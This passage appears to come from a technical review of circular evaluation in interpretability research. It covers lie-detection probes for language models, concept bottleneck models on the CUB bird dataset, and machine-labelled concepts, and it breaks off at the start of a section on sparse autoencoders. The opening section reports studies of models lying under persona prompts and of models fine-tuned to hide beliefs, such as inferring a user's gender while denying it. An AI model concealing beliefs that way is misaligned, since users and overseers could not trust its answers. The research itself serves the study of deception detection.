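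Smith and colleagues take one example from MASK, a test of honesty in language models. The prompt tells the model to play a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a lie, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK's rules would count this as dishonest, although the model may only have been writing fiction. In another case, researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini maintained that it was Qwen so firmly that Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed what it believed about itself, in which case the answer was honest. Any number of independent annotators could apply the same rule to these transcripts and agree on the wrong label.

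A probe trained on such labels may learn to detect the instruction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from an ordinary assistant and half from personas who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, perfectly predicts the label in this dataset. The researchers then placed the true and the false answers under the same persona prompt, so the prompt no longer predicted the label.

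They also tested whether the probes score obedience as truth. A user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rate "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, above "[11]". The table shows AUCs for five probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
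| Instructed honesty or lies, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus a third topic and orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes were trained on data in which the instructions revealed the label. When the prompts were the same, both fell below chance, usually ranking false answers as more truthful than true ones. Removing a cue should only bring a probe down to chance, but under a persona prompt the false answer also follows the instructions and is more likely, so a probe that relies on either feature ranks the answers in the wrong order.

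Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe themselves and designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the final column is unsurprising. Its result on the personas is more impressive because none of its training data involved them. The persona labels also depend on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a persona's false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, but Smith and colleagues doubt that role-play shows any intent to deceive.

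In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to establish what a model believes before calling its answer a lie. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide something and checked the hidden belief in each model's written reasoning. One model, for example, reasons that the user is a woman and chooses feminine word endings when it translates her sentence into French, but says it does not know her gender if she asks. Three detectors that read activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85 when models lied because a prompt told them to, but scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on the fine-tuned models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

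A language model that judged the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the fine-tuned models. Cooney and colleagues warn that this result is partly circular, because they selected models whose beliefs could be read in their reasoning. Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so a test set built this way contains only lies that some method can already detect.

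## Checking a concept bottleneck model trained on human labels

Scoring can be circular even when the labels come from people. The standard test for concept bottleneck models uses CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species in which people marked features such as wing colour. But researchers usually process these labels so that every bird of a species has the same concept labels, in both the training and test data. A model can then get a perfect concept score just by recognising the species.

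### How the CUB labels are made

Crowd workers who were not bird experts labelled CUB's 312 attributes, and only one worker labelled each attribute in a photograph. They also recorded how sure they were, from "not visible" to "definitely". Workers often chose different words for the same thing, so a species might have a red belly in some photographs and a rufous (reddish-brown) one in others.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduced this noise by majority vote. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the photographs of crows, every crow was labeled as having black wings. They then dropped all attributes that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, leaving 112 attributes. Most later work on CUB uses these 112 concepts and the voted labels.

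Voting is a sensible way to remove random mistakes because CUB has about 59 photographs per species, easily enough to outvote an occasional wrong label. But it also removes real differences between birds of the same species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can be wrong when part of a bird is hidden, or when birds of a species differ by sex or age.

Their other dataset, of knee x-rays, has separate labels for each image, but some labels also depend on the diagnosis. Radiologists recorded most of the concepts only for patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point. Following earlier researchers, Koh and colleagues marked these concepts as absent for everyone else. A model that recognises a healthy knee can therefore often match the labels without detecting bone spurs.

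### Looking up concepts from the species

Suppose a photograph shows a black tern swimming with its legs under water, and the voted label for black terns is "black legs". One model recognises the species from the head, outputs the 112 voted labels for black terns, and scores 100%. A second model marks only what is visible, so it leaves out the black legs and matches 111 of the 112 labels, or 99.1%.

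A user can't check the first model's answer about the legs against the photograph. The answer is also no evidence that the bird is a black tern, because the model worked it out from the species. One could still argue that the model is right, because the bird does have black legs. Shin, Jo and colleagues take this view of hidden parts in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023).

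The first model is wrong when a bird differs from most of its species. Shin and colleagues point out that most black terns in CUB have black underparts but some have white ones. If the swimming tern has white underparts, the first model marks black underparts as present and white ones as absent, and still scores 100%. The second model gets both right, and its score falls to 109 out of 112, or 97.3%. The first model's two mistakes are shared errors, which would occur even if every worker had labelled every photograph correctly.

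Shin and colleagues found that a model trained on voted labels could misidentify these white terns if it predicted their true colour. A user who corrected the colour could therefore make the species prediction worse. In another experiment, the researchers took photographs for which a model had predicted every concept correctly and set the concepts for hidden parts to "absent". The species error rose to more than seven times its original level, so the model had relied on concepts that were not visible in the photographs.

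A high concept score cannot rule out that a model looks everything up in this way. One of Koh and colleagues' models identified 76.0% of the birds and had a concept accuracy of 96.6%. A model that only looked up concepts would get all 112 right for the birds it identified. If it mistook each of the others for a species that shares 96 of the 112 labels, or 86%, its concept accuracy would be

0.76 + 0.24 × 0.86 ≈ 96.6%.

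That much overlap is plausible for species similar enough to be confused.

### Published scores and the original annotations

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the voted labels with the workers' original annotations for the same 112 concepts in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The two agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs, so a detector that matched the original annotations perfectly would score about 82% on the usual test, well below the scores of published models. The table includes concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score.

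| Source of the concepts | Trained by | Concept accuracy on voted labels | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, concepts and species learned together | Koh and colleagues | 96.9% | 80.1% |
| CBM, concepts and species learned separately | Koh and colleagues | 96.6% | 76.0% |
| CBM | Alshami and colleagues | 95% | 70% |
| CEM | Alshami and colleagues | 96% | 73% |
| CBM | Saralajew and colleagues | 94.8% | 72.6% |
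| CEM | Saralajew and colleagues | 94.9% | 76.9% |
| Workers' original annotations | – | 82% | 37.5% |

The 37.5% in the last row is the best result Saralajew and colleagues got when they trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' annotations alone.

They also trained models on each set of labels and tested them on both.

| Model | Trained on | Accuracy on voted labels | Accuracy on original annotations |
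|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Voted labels | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| CEM | Voted labels | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| CBM | Original annotations | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| CEM | Original annotations | 84.1% | 79.8% |

The models trained on voted labels scored 81% on the original annotations, almost 14 points lower than on the voted labels. That is close to the 82% that an exact copy of the voted labels would score. But the models trained on the original annotations did no better on those annotations than the models trained on voted labels, and they scored higher on the voted labels than on the annotations they were trained on. This suggests that many of the original annotations contain random errors that no model could predict.

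Even 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because most concepts are absent from most birds. The AUC was about 0.65 for models trained and tested on the original annotations, compared with about 0.90 for those trained and tested on voted labels.

### Why 82% is not a clean ceiling

When a worker's annotation differs from the voted label, the mistake may be the worker's. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of a bird's head for which the worker had also labelled the body and tail. The 82% therefore understates how well a perfect detector would do on the usual test.

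The agreement formula gives an idea of how much. Suppose the workers are wrong on 10% of pairs, and their errors are independent of those in the voted labels. An agreement of 82% then means that the voted labels are also wrong on 10% of pairs, since 1 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.82. A perfect detector would score 90% against the voted labels. For a perfect detector to score 96.6%, as Koh and colleagues' model did, with the same 82% agreement, the workers would have to be wrong on about 16% of pairs.

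It is unclear whether the workers were that unreliable. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the annotations marked "definitely", about 55% of the total, agreement rose to just 84%. Guessing therefore does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, but workers can also be confident and wrong, for example when they label a rufous belly as red.

In about 65% of the conflicts, the worker marked a concept as present and the voted label was "absent". A hidden part usually causes the opposite conflict, so hidden parts probably explain the conflicts in at most 6% of all pairs. The other 12% include both birds with unusual plumage and worker mistakes, and nobody has measured the share of each.

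Some evidence favours voting. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), Collins, Barker and colleagues had 89 people relabel photographs from the CUB test set. Each person labelled two birds and gave a probability for every option they thought plausible. The researchers checked the answers by hand and found mistakes. They also found that people rarely chose the colour "buff", even where it fitted. The researchers consider labels averaged over a species much less noisy than one person's answers, though "not definitive ground truth".

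These new labels, published as *CUB-S*, came from new annotators, but they can't be used to separate workers' mistakes from real differences between birds either. That would take several people per photograph, and most of the photographs have only one new annotator. About half of the photographs are also ones that the researchers' models had got wrong.

### How much the concepts reveal about the species

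The voted labels identify the species almost perfectly. When Shin and colleagues replaced all of a model's predicted concepts with voted labels, its species error fell to zero. The workers' original annotations predict the species with only 37.5% accuracy, far better than the 0.5% expected from guessing but about half of what published models achieve.

The 37.5% is not a strict limit, because the workers' mistakes make the species harder to identify and a model can pick up shades of colour that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Still, the gap is large enough that it is worth asking where the models get the rest of their information.

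Saralajew and colleagues trained models to predict only the voted concept labels. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the species from the trained models' concept scores, to measure how much information about the species the scores contain. They repeated this with networks that compute each score from a single small patch of the 224-pixel-wide photograph.

| What each concept score can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
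|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| A 33-pixel patch | 90.4% | 43% |
| A 17-pixel patch | 84.0% | 32% |
| A 9-pixel patch | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, the concept scores contain about as much information about the species as the workers' annotations. Much of the additional information therefore seems to come from elsewhere in the photograph. But the comparison is not exact, because the networks differ in other ways. A small patch also cannot show the shape of a wing, so some of the drop may occur because concepts are harder to detect.

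Training for the final task also changed the concept scores, making them more useful for naming birds but less accurate. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the 33-pixel model to predict species as well as concepts, the accuracy of species predictions made from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but its concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

### Which part of the bird the model uses

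The 33-pixel model lets researchers trace each concept score to the patch that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often this patch was within about 34 pixels of the right body part, counting only concepts that were present and that the model had detected.

| Body part named by the concept | Trained on voted labels | Trained on original annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
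| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The model trained on voted labels mostly used the head, even for concepts about the body, wings and tail. We would expect this if the model infers concepts from the species, because the head identifies the species well and all birds of a species have the same voted labels. The model trained on the original annotations used the head much less. Since the two models differ only in their labels, the voting must have caused much of the problem. Neither model located tails or legs well, perhaps because these parts are small.

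Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part that a concept refers to. The 33-pixel model with voted labels scores concepts from −1 to 1. Blurring the head lowered its scores for head concepts by 0.755 on average, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their concepts by only 0.135.

The CEM's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, hardly changed. Blurring the correct part lowered them by 0.034, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area. Yet the CEM's species prediction changed in 19.4% of cases, so a user would often have seen almost the same concepts next to a different species.

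One reason is that a CEM can use information that its concept scores do not show. A classifier trained on the scores alone named 69.7% of the species, compared with 76.9% for the CEM itself. The classifier reached 75.0% with access to the lists of numbers behind the scores.

### Concept accuracy and grounding in CBM-Bench

A concept prediction is *grounded* if it depends on the part of the image that shows the concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gave examples in which predictions of wing pattern or leg colour depended on the whole bird. In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues measured grounding for six kinds of concept bottleneck model on three datasets. They used an attribution method, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, and calculated the share of positive contributions that fell inside the region showing the concept.

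| Dataset | Concept accuracy of five models | Concept accuracy of the sixth (MCBM) | Grounding of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 95–96% | 72% | 26–40% |
| PartImageNet | 98–99% | 98% | 11–17% |
| Pascal-Part | 96–97% | 77% | 6–7% |

High concept accuracy does not guarantee good grounding. On CUB, a basic CBM and a CEM differed by one point in concept accuracy but by 12 points in grounding. The models also did poorly on SUB, a set of generated bird pictures with one attribute swapped.

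The exact grounding scores are less meaningful than they look in the comparison, partly because they vary with the attribution method. The basic CBM scored 28%, 65% or 22% on CUB, depending on the method. Small regions also tend to get low scores, which may explain much of the difference between datasets. Blurring a body part is a more direct test because it doesn't require estimating each pixel's contribution.

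Alshami and colleagues also measured leakage, meaning extra task information in the concept scores. Leakage was close to zero for "hard" models, which pass on each concept as yes or no, and higher for "soft" models, which pass on a number.

A model that copies its reference labels exactly shows no leakage. On CUB, the voted labels practically guarantee low measured leakage even for hard models that copy them imperfectly. Suppose 50 of the 200 species have a concept. The species determines the voted label, so the label carries 0.81 bits of information about the species, the most that any yes-or-no answer with this frequency can carry. The predictions of a hard model that marks the concept as present equally often cannot carry more, so its measured leakage is zero.

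### When extra information is legitimate

Researchers disagree about whether leakage is harmful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some of it is necessary, because most concept lists leave out something the task requires. For instance, a model can hardly identify reptiles if its list omits scales.

The results for PartImageNet support this. The dataset has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and Alshami and colleagues report that a classifier given the correct concepts reaches only about 12% task accuracy. The hard models reached 9% to 10% and the soft models reached 71% to 75%, so the soft models relied mostly on other information. Concept accuracy did not reveal this, because it was at least 98% for all the models.

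*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is that the extra information makes up for what the concept list omits:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

where Y is the species, X the image, C the concepts and R the additional information. In words, once the concepts are known, R reveals about as much about the species as the whole image does. The second condition is that the information about each concept stays in its own part of the model, separate from R, so that a user can correct the concept without disturbing the rest.

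The paper tests the idea on CUB with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the species, and one with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3%. Their concept AUCs were nearly equal (0.939 and 0.937). The second model was trained with a penalty for species errors that remained after all concepts were set to their reference labels, which encourages a model to use corrections properly. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most important inputs for each species, about as many as two training runs of the model without leakage. This is good evidence that extra information need not replace the concepts as a model's most important inputs.

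Leakage can also let a model classify well with irrelevant concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's concepts with terms from Roman law or random strings of letters, and the model still classified more than 85% of images correctly across 100 classes. It computed its concepts and then its final answer in two linear steps, which are equivalent to a single linear step from image to class. Tapli and colleagues recommend comparing relevant and irrelevant concept lists as a standard test.

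Whether CUB's concept list is incomplete depends on the labels. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* calls the full list of 112 complete because each species has its own set of majority-voted labels. Saralajew and colleagues call it incomplete because what workers saw in a photograph is often not enough to name the bird. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) counts CUB as complete with majority voting and incomplete without it. A team that defends extra information because photographs show too few of the concepts should therefore not measure concept accuracy with voted labels.

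Benign leakage also differs from copying labels. Given a photograph of a black tern with white underparts, a model with benign leakage can mark the underparts as white and still name the species from other information, while a model that copies the voted labels marks them as black. An evaluator can collect photographs in which several people agree that a bird differs from its species' voted label, and check how often the model's answer matches the photograph rather than the label.

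Two further tests use ordinary photographs. If the evaluator blurs the part that a concept refers to, the concept score should fall, even if the model can still name the species from the rest of the bird. If a user corrects a concept to match the photograph, the species prediction should not get worse. Shin and colleagues' white tern example suggests that a model trained on voted labels can fail the second test.

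## Checking a concept bottleneck model trained on machine labels

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many recent concept bottleneck models learn from labels that another model produced. Using that same model to label the test set is the cheapest option, but it makes the concept score circular. An evaluator judging such a score needs to know which model produced each set of labels and how closely those labels match human ones.

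### How models replace human labels

For images, the usual annotator is CLIP, a pair of networks trained to turn pictures and text into lists of numbers that are similar when a picture and caption belong together. CLIP's score for "red beak" in a photograph is the cosine similarity between the photograph's list and the phrase's list, which is higher the more closely they point in the same direction. A *label-free CBM* learns to reproduce these scores. *LaBo* (Language in a Bottle) passes them directly to its final classifier and has no concept detector other than CLIP.

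*VLG-CBM* learns from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws a box around each match for a given description. This gives yes-or-no labels, and the boxes help filter out doubtful ones. A chat model that accepts images, such as LLaVA, can also answer whether a concept is present.

Concept bottleneck models for text also use machine labels. *CB-LLM* gets them from a sentence-embedding model, which compares a text with a concept's name much as CLIP compares a picture with words. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) introduces *CT-CBM*, which learns from a language model's labels. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduces *BC-LLM*, which has a language model answer a yes-or-no question for each concept.

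| Model | Who proposes the concepts | Who labels the training data | Who detects concepts in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | GPT-3 | CLIP | Trained network |
| LaBo | GPT-3 | CLIP | CLIP |
| VLG-CBM | A language model | Grounding DINO | Trained network |
| CB-LLM | ChatGPT | A sentence-embedding model | Trained network |
| CT-CBM | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-9B | Trained network |
| BC-LLM | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |

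The annotator can be used again in several later steps. It may label the test set or help decide which concepts the model keeps, and CT-CBM uses it for both. It may also decide whether a concept the model found matches the intended one, as in BC-LLM. In LaBo and BC-LLM, the annotator is itself the detector, so comparing the detector with the annotator's labels would give a near-perfect score whatever the input contains.

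Machine-written concept lists can also include concepts that don't apply to the images. The original lists for CUB, the bird dataset, had 370 concepts for the label-free CBM, 723 for VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 for LaBo. They include "a loud caw", which no photograph can show, and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which describes a mineral. CLIP still gives every photograph a score for "a loud caw". A model that learned to reproduce those scores would do well on held-out CLIP scores, and an evaluator could wrongly report that it detects cawing.

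### Comparing machine labels with reference labels

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues compared three machine annotators with existing labels in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, which appeared in a journal in 2026. They used three datasets:

- Shapes3D has computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. Its 42 concepts are colours, sizes and shapes, and the correct labels are known because a program drew the pictures. The final task is to spot a red pill.
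- CelebA has photographs of celebrities with human labels for features such as glasses or a moustache. The task is to predict the person's gender from 39 of them.
- CUB has its usual 112 concepts, and the task is to name the species.

All annotators used the dataset's concept list, so every concept had a reference label. The table gives each annotator's precision, then recall, averaged over concepts.

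| Annotator | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

CLIP gives a score instead of a yes or no, so the researchers chose a cut-off for each concept using reference labels from part of the test set. This tuning, which the others did not have, makes CLIP's figures somewhat optimistic.

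Each Shapes3D picture shows exactly five of the 42 concepts, or 12%. Answering "present" at random 12% of the time would give a precision and a recall of 0.12, so LLaVA's labels were barely better than guesses. A detector that copied those labels exactly would score 100% against held-out LLaVA labels but about 79% against the correct labels. A detector that always answered "absent" would score 88% against the correct labels.

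Debole and colleagues suggest that the artificial pictures are too unlike these models' training data, and doubt that the models have trouble with colours and shapes as such. The concept list probably made things worse, because its eight sizes, from "miniscule" to "enormous", are hard to tell apart without seeing the other pictures. The researchers also recorded a concept as absent when LLaVA gave no clear answer twice in a row. LLaVA-Phi3, the version they used, is small and old by current standards, so a newer model might do much better.

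The CelebA figures are hard to interpret for a different reason. CelebA's concepts include "attractive", "big nose" and "young", and a machine label for one of these is not necessarily wrong when it differs from the human label.

### Why the CUB figures are so high

Grounding DINO's precision was 0.97 on CUB, but no more than 0.56 on the other datasets. The model may be better at recognising concepts in birds, but the reference labels may also have raised its score, because they are probably the voted labels that give every bird of a species the same concepts. Debole and colleagues do not state which version they used, but they write that the concepts are sufficient to identify the species. This is true of the voted labels but not of the workers' original annotations.

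Scores against voted labels are less informative about individual photographs. Since most concepts are absent from most birds, a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90 imply that Grounding DINO matched at least about 94% of the labels. The workers' annotations matched the voted labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The detector therefore reproduced the description of a typical bird better than people who had looked at the actual one. Mistakes by the workers could explain much of the difference. But an annotator that marked only what it saw would miss hidden legs and disagree with the voted labels about unusual plumage, and Grounding DINO matched so many of the labels that it can rarely have done either.

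If the reference labels were the original annotations after all, the figures would be even harder to believe, because the models that Saralajew and colleagues trained on those annotations matched only about 80% of them.

LLaVA had a more direct route to the voted labels. According to the study's preprint, LLaVA's prompt began with "This is an image of" and the class name, then asked about the concept. A model that has learned that black terns have black legs could answer without using the photograph. Evaluators who read a pipeline's prompts should look for class names, because they can lead a model to label what is typical of the species instead of what the photograph shows.

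On CelebA, the class is the person's gender. The example prompt for that dataset leaves out the opening sentence, so it is unclear whether the full prompt told LLaVA the gender before asking about a moustache or lipstick. If it did, the concept labels could contain the answer to the final task. The model trained on LLaVA's labels had the worst leakage score on CelebA, 0.99 out of 1. But VLG-CBM, which does not use LLaVA, scored 0.92, so the prompt cannot be the only possible cause.

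### Concept scores and final-task scores

Debole and colleagues then trained a model on each kind of label. The table lists each model's concept score, followed by its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the final task.

| Model | Source of labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | Reference labels | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.95 | 0.91, 0.69 |
| Simple CBM | LLaVA | 0.17, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.95 | 0.43, 0.66 |
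| LaBo | CLIP | 0.31, 0.76 | 0.38, 0.97 | 0.25, 0.27 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.31, 0.96 | 0.41, 0.99 | 0.25, 0.68 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.24, 0.52 | 0.32, 0.98 | 0.79, 0.60 |

The researchers define the concept score as the usual AUC, averaged over concepts. A score of 0.17 would mean that a model usually ranks pictures without a concept above pictures with it. This is strange because a model trained on nearly random labels should score close to 0.5.

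The reported AUCs for the annotators' own labels do not fit this definition either. For yes-or-no labels, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. LLaVA's precision and recall on Shapes3D imply a sensitivity of 0.13 and a specificity of about 0.88, so its AUC should be about 0.51, but the reported figure is 0.37.

The concept score may really be the area under a precision–recall curve, where guessing scores only the share of positive cases. That share is 0.12 on Shapes3D, so 0.17 and 0.31 would be slightly better than guessing. This is a conjecture, and it does not explain the 0.37. Until someone checks the code, it is safer not to treat scores below 0.5 as worse than chance, and to use them only to rank models on the same dataset.

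However the scores are interpreted, a high final-task score is poor evidence that machine-labelled concepts are right. On Shapes3D, the label-free CBM detected the red pill almost as well as the standard CBM did, though its concepts were far worse. On CelebA, all four machine-labelled models matched or beat the standard CBM on the final task but had lower concept scores.

One reason is the shortcut Tapli and colleagues call the linearity problem. Like the model they tested with terms from Roman law, the label-free CBM in this study computes its concepts and then its answer in two linear steps, so the concept names need not mean anything.

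All the CUB models except LaBo had another shortcut, because they started from a network already trained to recognise the 200 species. In the standard CBM and the LLaVA version, the concept layer took that network's 200 species outputs as input. Such a model can infer the concepts from the species, and its final-task score mostly reflects the network it started from. LaBo, without this advantage, reached an F1 of only 0.27.

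### Does CLIP respond to the concept or to the class?

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP's scores for a concept depend on the concept being visible in the image. For a concept such as a tail, they compared images of one animal class with the tail visible, images of the same class without a visible tail, and images of a class that never has a tail. They drew the images at random, averaged CLIP's scores for each group, and repeated this ten times for each combination of classes and concept.

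The images show everyday objects from ImageNet, birds from CUB, and historic buildings from MonumAI, where the concepts are elements such as arches and domes. The failure rate is how often the images without a concept got a higher average than the images with it.

| Dataset | Same class, concept present | Same class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
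| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |

Guessing would fail 50% of the time, so CLIP did no better than chance on CUB and only a little better on the other two. Within a class, the presence of the concept changed the average score by at most 0.17, while changing the class lowered it by 1.4 to 4.4. CLIP's score for "tail" thus seems to depend mainly on whether that kind of animal has one.

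The result is more convincing because averaging over a group should make a small but real difference easier to see. CLIP may still be useful as an annotator. It separated the classes clearly, which may be enough for a concept that never varies within a class, although the label for such a concept adds no information beyond the class name.

CLIP's scores can therefore have the same defect as CUB's voted labels. A model trained on them can learn to predict a tail whenever it recognises a fox. If the test labels also come from CLIP, the model gets full credit for predicting a tail even when a bush hides it.

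This check is easy to repeat for any annotator that gives scores. For each concept, the evaluator needs images that people have sorted by whether the concept is visible. The images must all come from one class, because otherwise an annotator that only recognises the class would pass.

### How CT-CBM and CB-LLM score concept detection

Bhan and colleagues build CT-CBM's concepts much as Guide Labs built Atlas. Gemma-2-9B lists the topics of each text, and the researchers group similar topics into concepts, which Gemma then names. They also tried a more compute-intensive method from an earlier model, C3M, in which Gemma labels every text for each concept separately. With both methods, Gemma labelled the training, development and test texts. The concept score is the F1 between the detector's predictions and Gemma's labels, and the researchers report no human check of those labels.

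The scores depend heavily on how Gemma did the labelling. The table shows CT-CBM's concept F1 when it reads texts with BERT.

| Dataset | Gemma labels each concept separately | Gemma's topics, grouped into concepts |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| DBpedia | 92.9 | 81.1 |
| Movie Genre | 84.5 | 50.4 |

Bhan and colleagues conclude that the grouped concepts are harder to classify. They may be right, since the concept lists differ. But grouping probably also produces worse labels, because a text about finance is labelled with the finance concept only if Gemma happened to name a financial topic. A low F1 score could therefore come from a hard concept or from bad labels.

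Gemma's labels also influence which concepts CT-CBM keeps. Each candidate concept's score is its importance to the final task multiplied by how easy it is to detect. To measure how easy a concept is to detect, the researchers find the direction in the classifier's internal space that separates texts with the concept from texts without it. They mark as positive the half of the development texts that lie furthest in that direction, then compute F1 against Gemma's labels.

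Dropping concepts that a model cannot detect is sensible, but it can favour badly labelled concepts. Suppose Gemma marks every text containing "bank" as finance but labels another concept with attention to context. The keyword rule is easier to learn, so the finance concept is more likely to be kept. The calculation also favours common concepts. If a concept occurs in 10% of texts and the method marks 50% as positive, the F1 cannot exceed 0.33, even if the method ranks the texts perfectly. For a concept that occurs in half of the texts, the F1 can reach 1.

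CT-CBM is harder to compare with other models because it was tested only on concepts that had passed its own selection. It kept 12 to 19 concepts, while C3M and CB-LLM used 41 to 78. With separately labelled concepts, CT-CBM had the highest concept F1 on all five datasets. When the researchers left out the detectability score, its F1 fell from 84.5 to 76.4 on Movie Genre and by two points or less on AG News and DBpedia. Selection by detectability therefore explains some of the lead on Movie Genre and little on the other two, though the remaining concepts may still have been easier than C3M's.

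CB-LLM did worst, with F1 scores between 25 and 69. It learns to reproduce similarity scores from a sentence-embedding model, and Bhan and colleagues converted its numerical outputs to yes or no for the comparison. They do not state which labels they used to score these yes-or-no answers. If they used Gemma's, CB-LLM lost points wherever the similarity scores it had learned from conflicted with Gemma's labels, even where those labels were wrong. CT-CBM had learned from Gemma's labels and would not have lost those points.

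Some of CT-CBM's explanations suggest that a human check would have been worthwhile. In one news story, the researchers replaced "Pfizer" with "NVIDIA" and the drug "Celebrex" with "AI". The predicted category changed from business to technology, as intended, but the main concept changed from "Financial terms related to money" to "Security and identification methods". Either the detector was wrong or the concept has a misleading name. Measuring agreement with Gemma's labels would not reveal a misleading name, because the score does not depend on the name.

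### When does a discovered concept count as correct?

BC-LLM searches for concepts instead of starting from a fixed list. A language model proposes candidate questions, such as "Does the note mention the patient smoking?", and answers them for every text. A statistical procedure then keeps the questions that help predict the outcome. To test whether this finds the right concepts, Feng and colleagues took real hospital notes and generated an artificial outcome from five facts about each patient: alcohol, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. BC-LLM had to identify those five facts from the notes and outcomes.

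A discovered concept is rarely worded exactly like the original, so the researchers had a language model annotate the notes for both concepts and compared the annotations. They counted the concepts as a match if the correlation between the two sets of annotations was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Negative correlations count because one question may be phrased as the opposite of the other. If the answer to each question is "yes" for half of the notes, a correlation of 0.5 means that the answers match on 75% of them.

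This rule is fairly lenient, and two different facts that often occur together could pass it. The researchers therefore read the pairs that passed and found that they were always closely related. That is good evidence against false matches, although closely related concepts are not always the same. In their example, a patient's smoking history counts as a match for current smoking. They do not report checking the pairs that failed, so the rule may have rejected some correct concepts.

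Reading the pairs also cannot show whether the annotations are right. Suppose the language model counts "denies tobacco use" as smoking. It would probably make the same mistake for "Does the patient smoke?" and "Does the patient use tobacco?", so the two sets of annotations would correlate strongly. A person comparing the two questions would rightly approve the match without noticing that the model had mislabeled the notes.

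In another experiment, Feng and colleagues predicted whether heart failure patients would return to hospital. Four outside clinicians rated how relevant each concept was to that risk, from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and those from the other methods averaged 2.1 or less. The clinicians judged the questions, not GPT-4o's answers to them, so a concept such as "substance dependence" could get a high rating even if GPT-4o often misread the notes.

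The readmission outcomes did not come from a language model, so the final-task result is independent of the annotator. Adding BC-LLM's concepts to the hospital's existing model raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64 on 500 held-out patients, with a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.70 for the new model. GPT-4o's answers may therefore contain some useful information about risk, but wrong answers can also improve prediction. If GPT-4o marked every patient with a long social history as dependent on drugs, and those patients returned more often, the concept would improve the prediction even though it actually measured the length of the social history.

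## Checking sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without concept labels, so each feature is at first just a number that is higher on some texts than on others. Researchers then have to decide which concept each feature detects, and because a dictionary can contain more than 100,000 features, they usually leave this to a language model. If a language model also judges whether the chosen concept fits, both steps can make the same mistakes, and the score becomes circular even though the SAE was trained without labels.

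### How explain-and-score works

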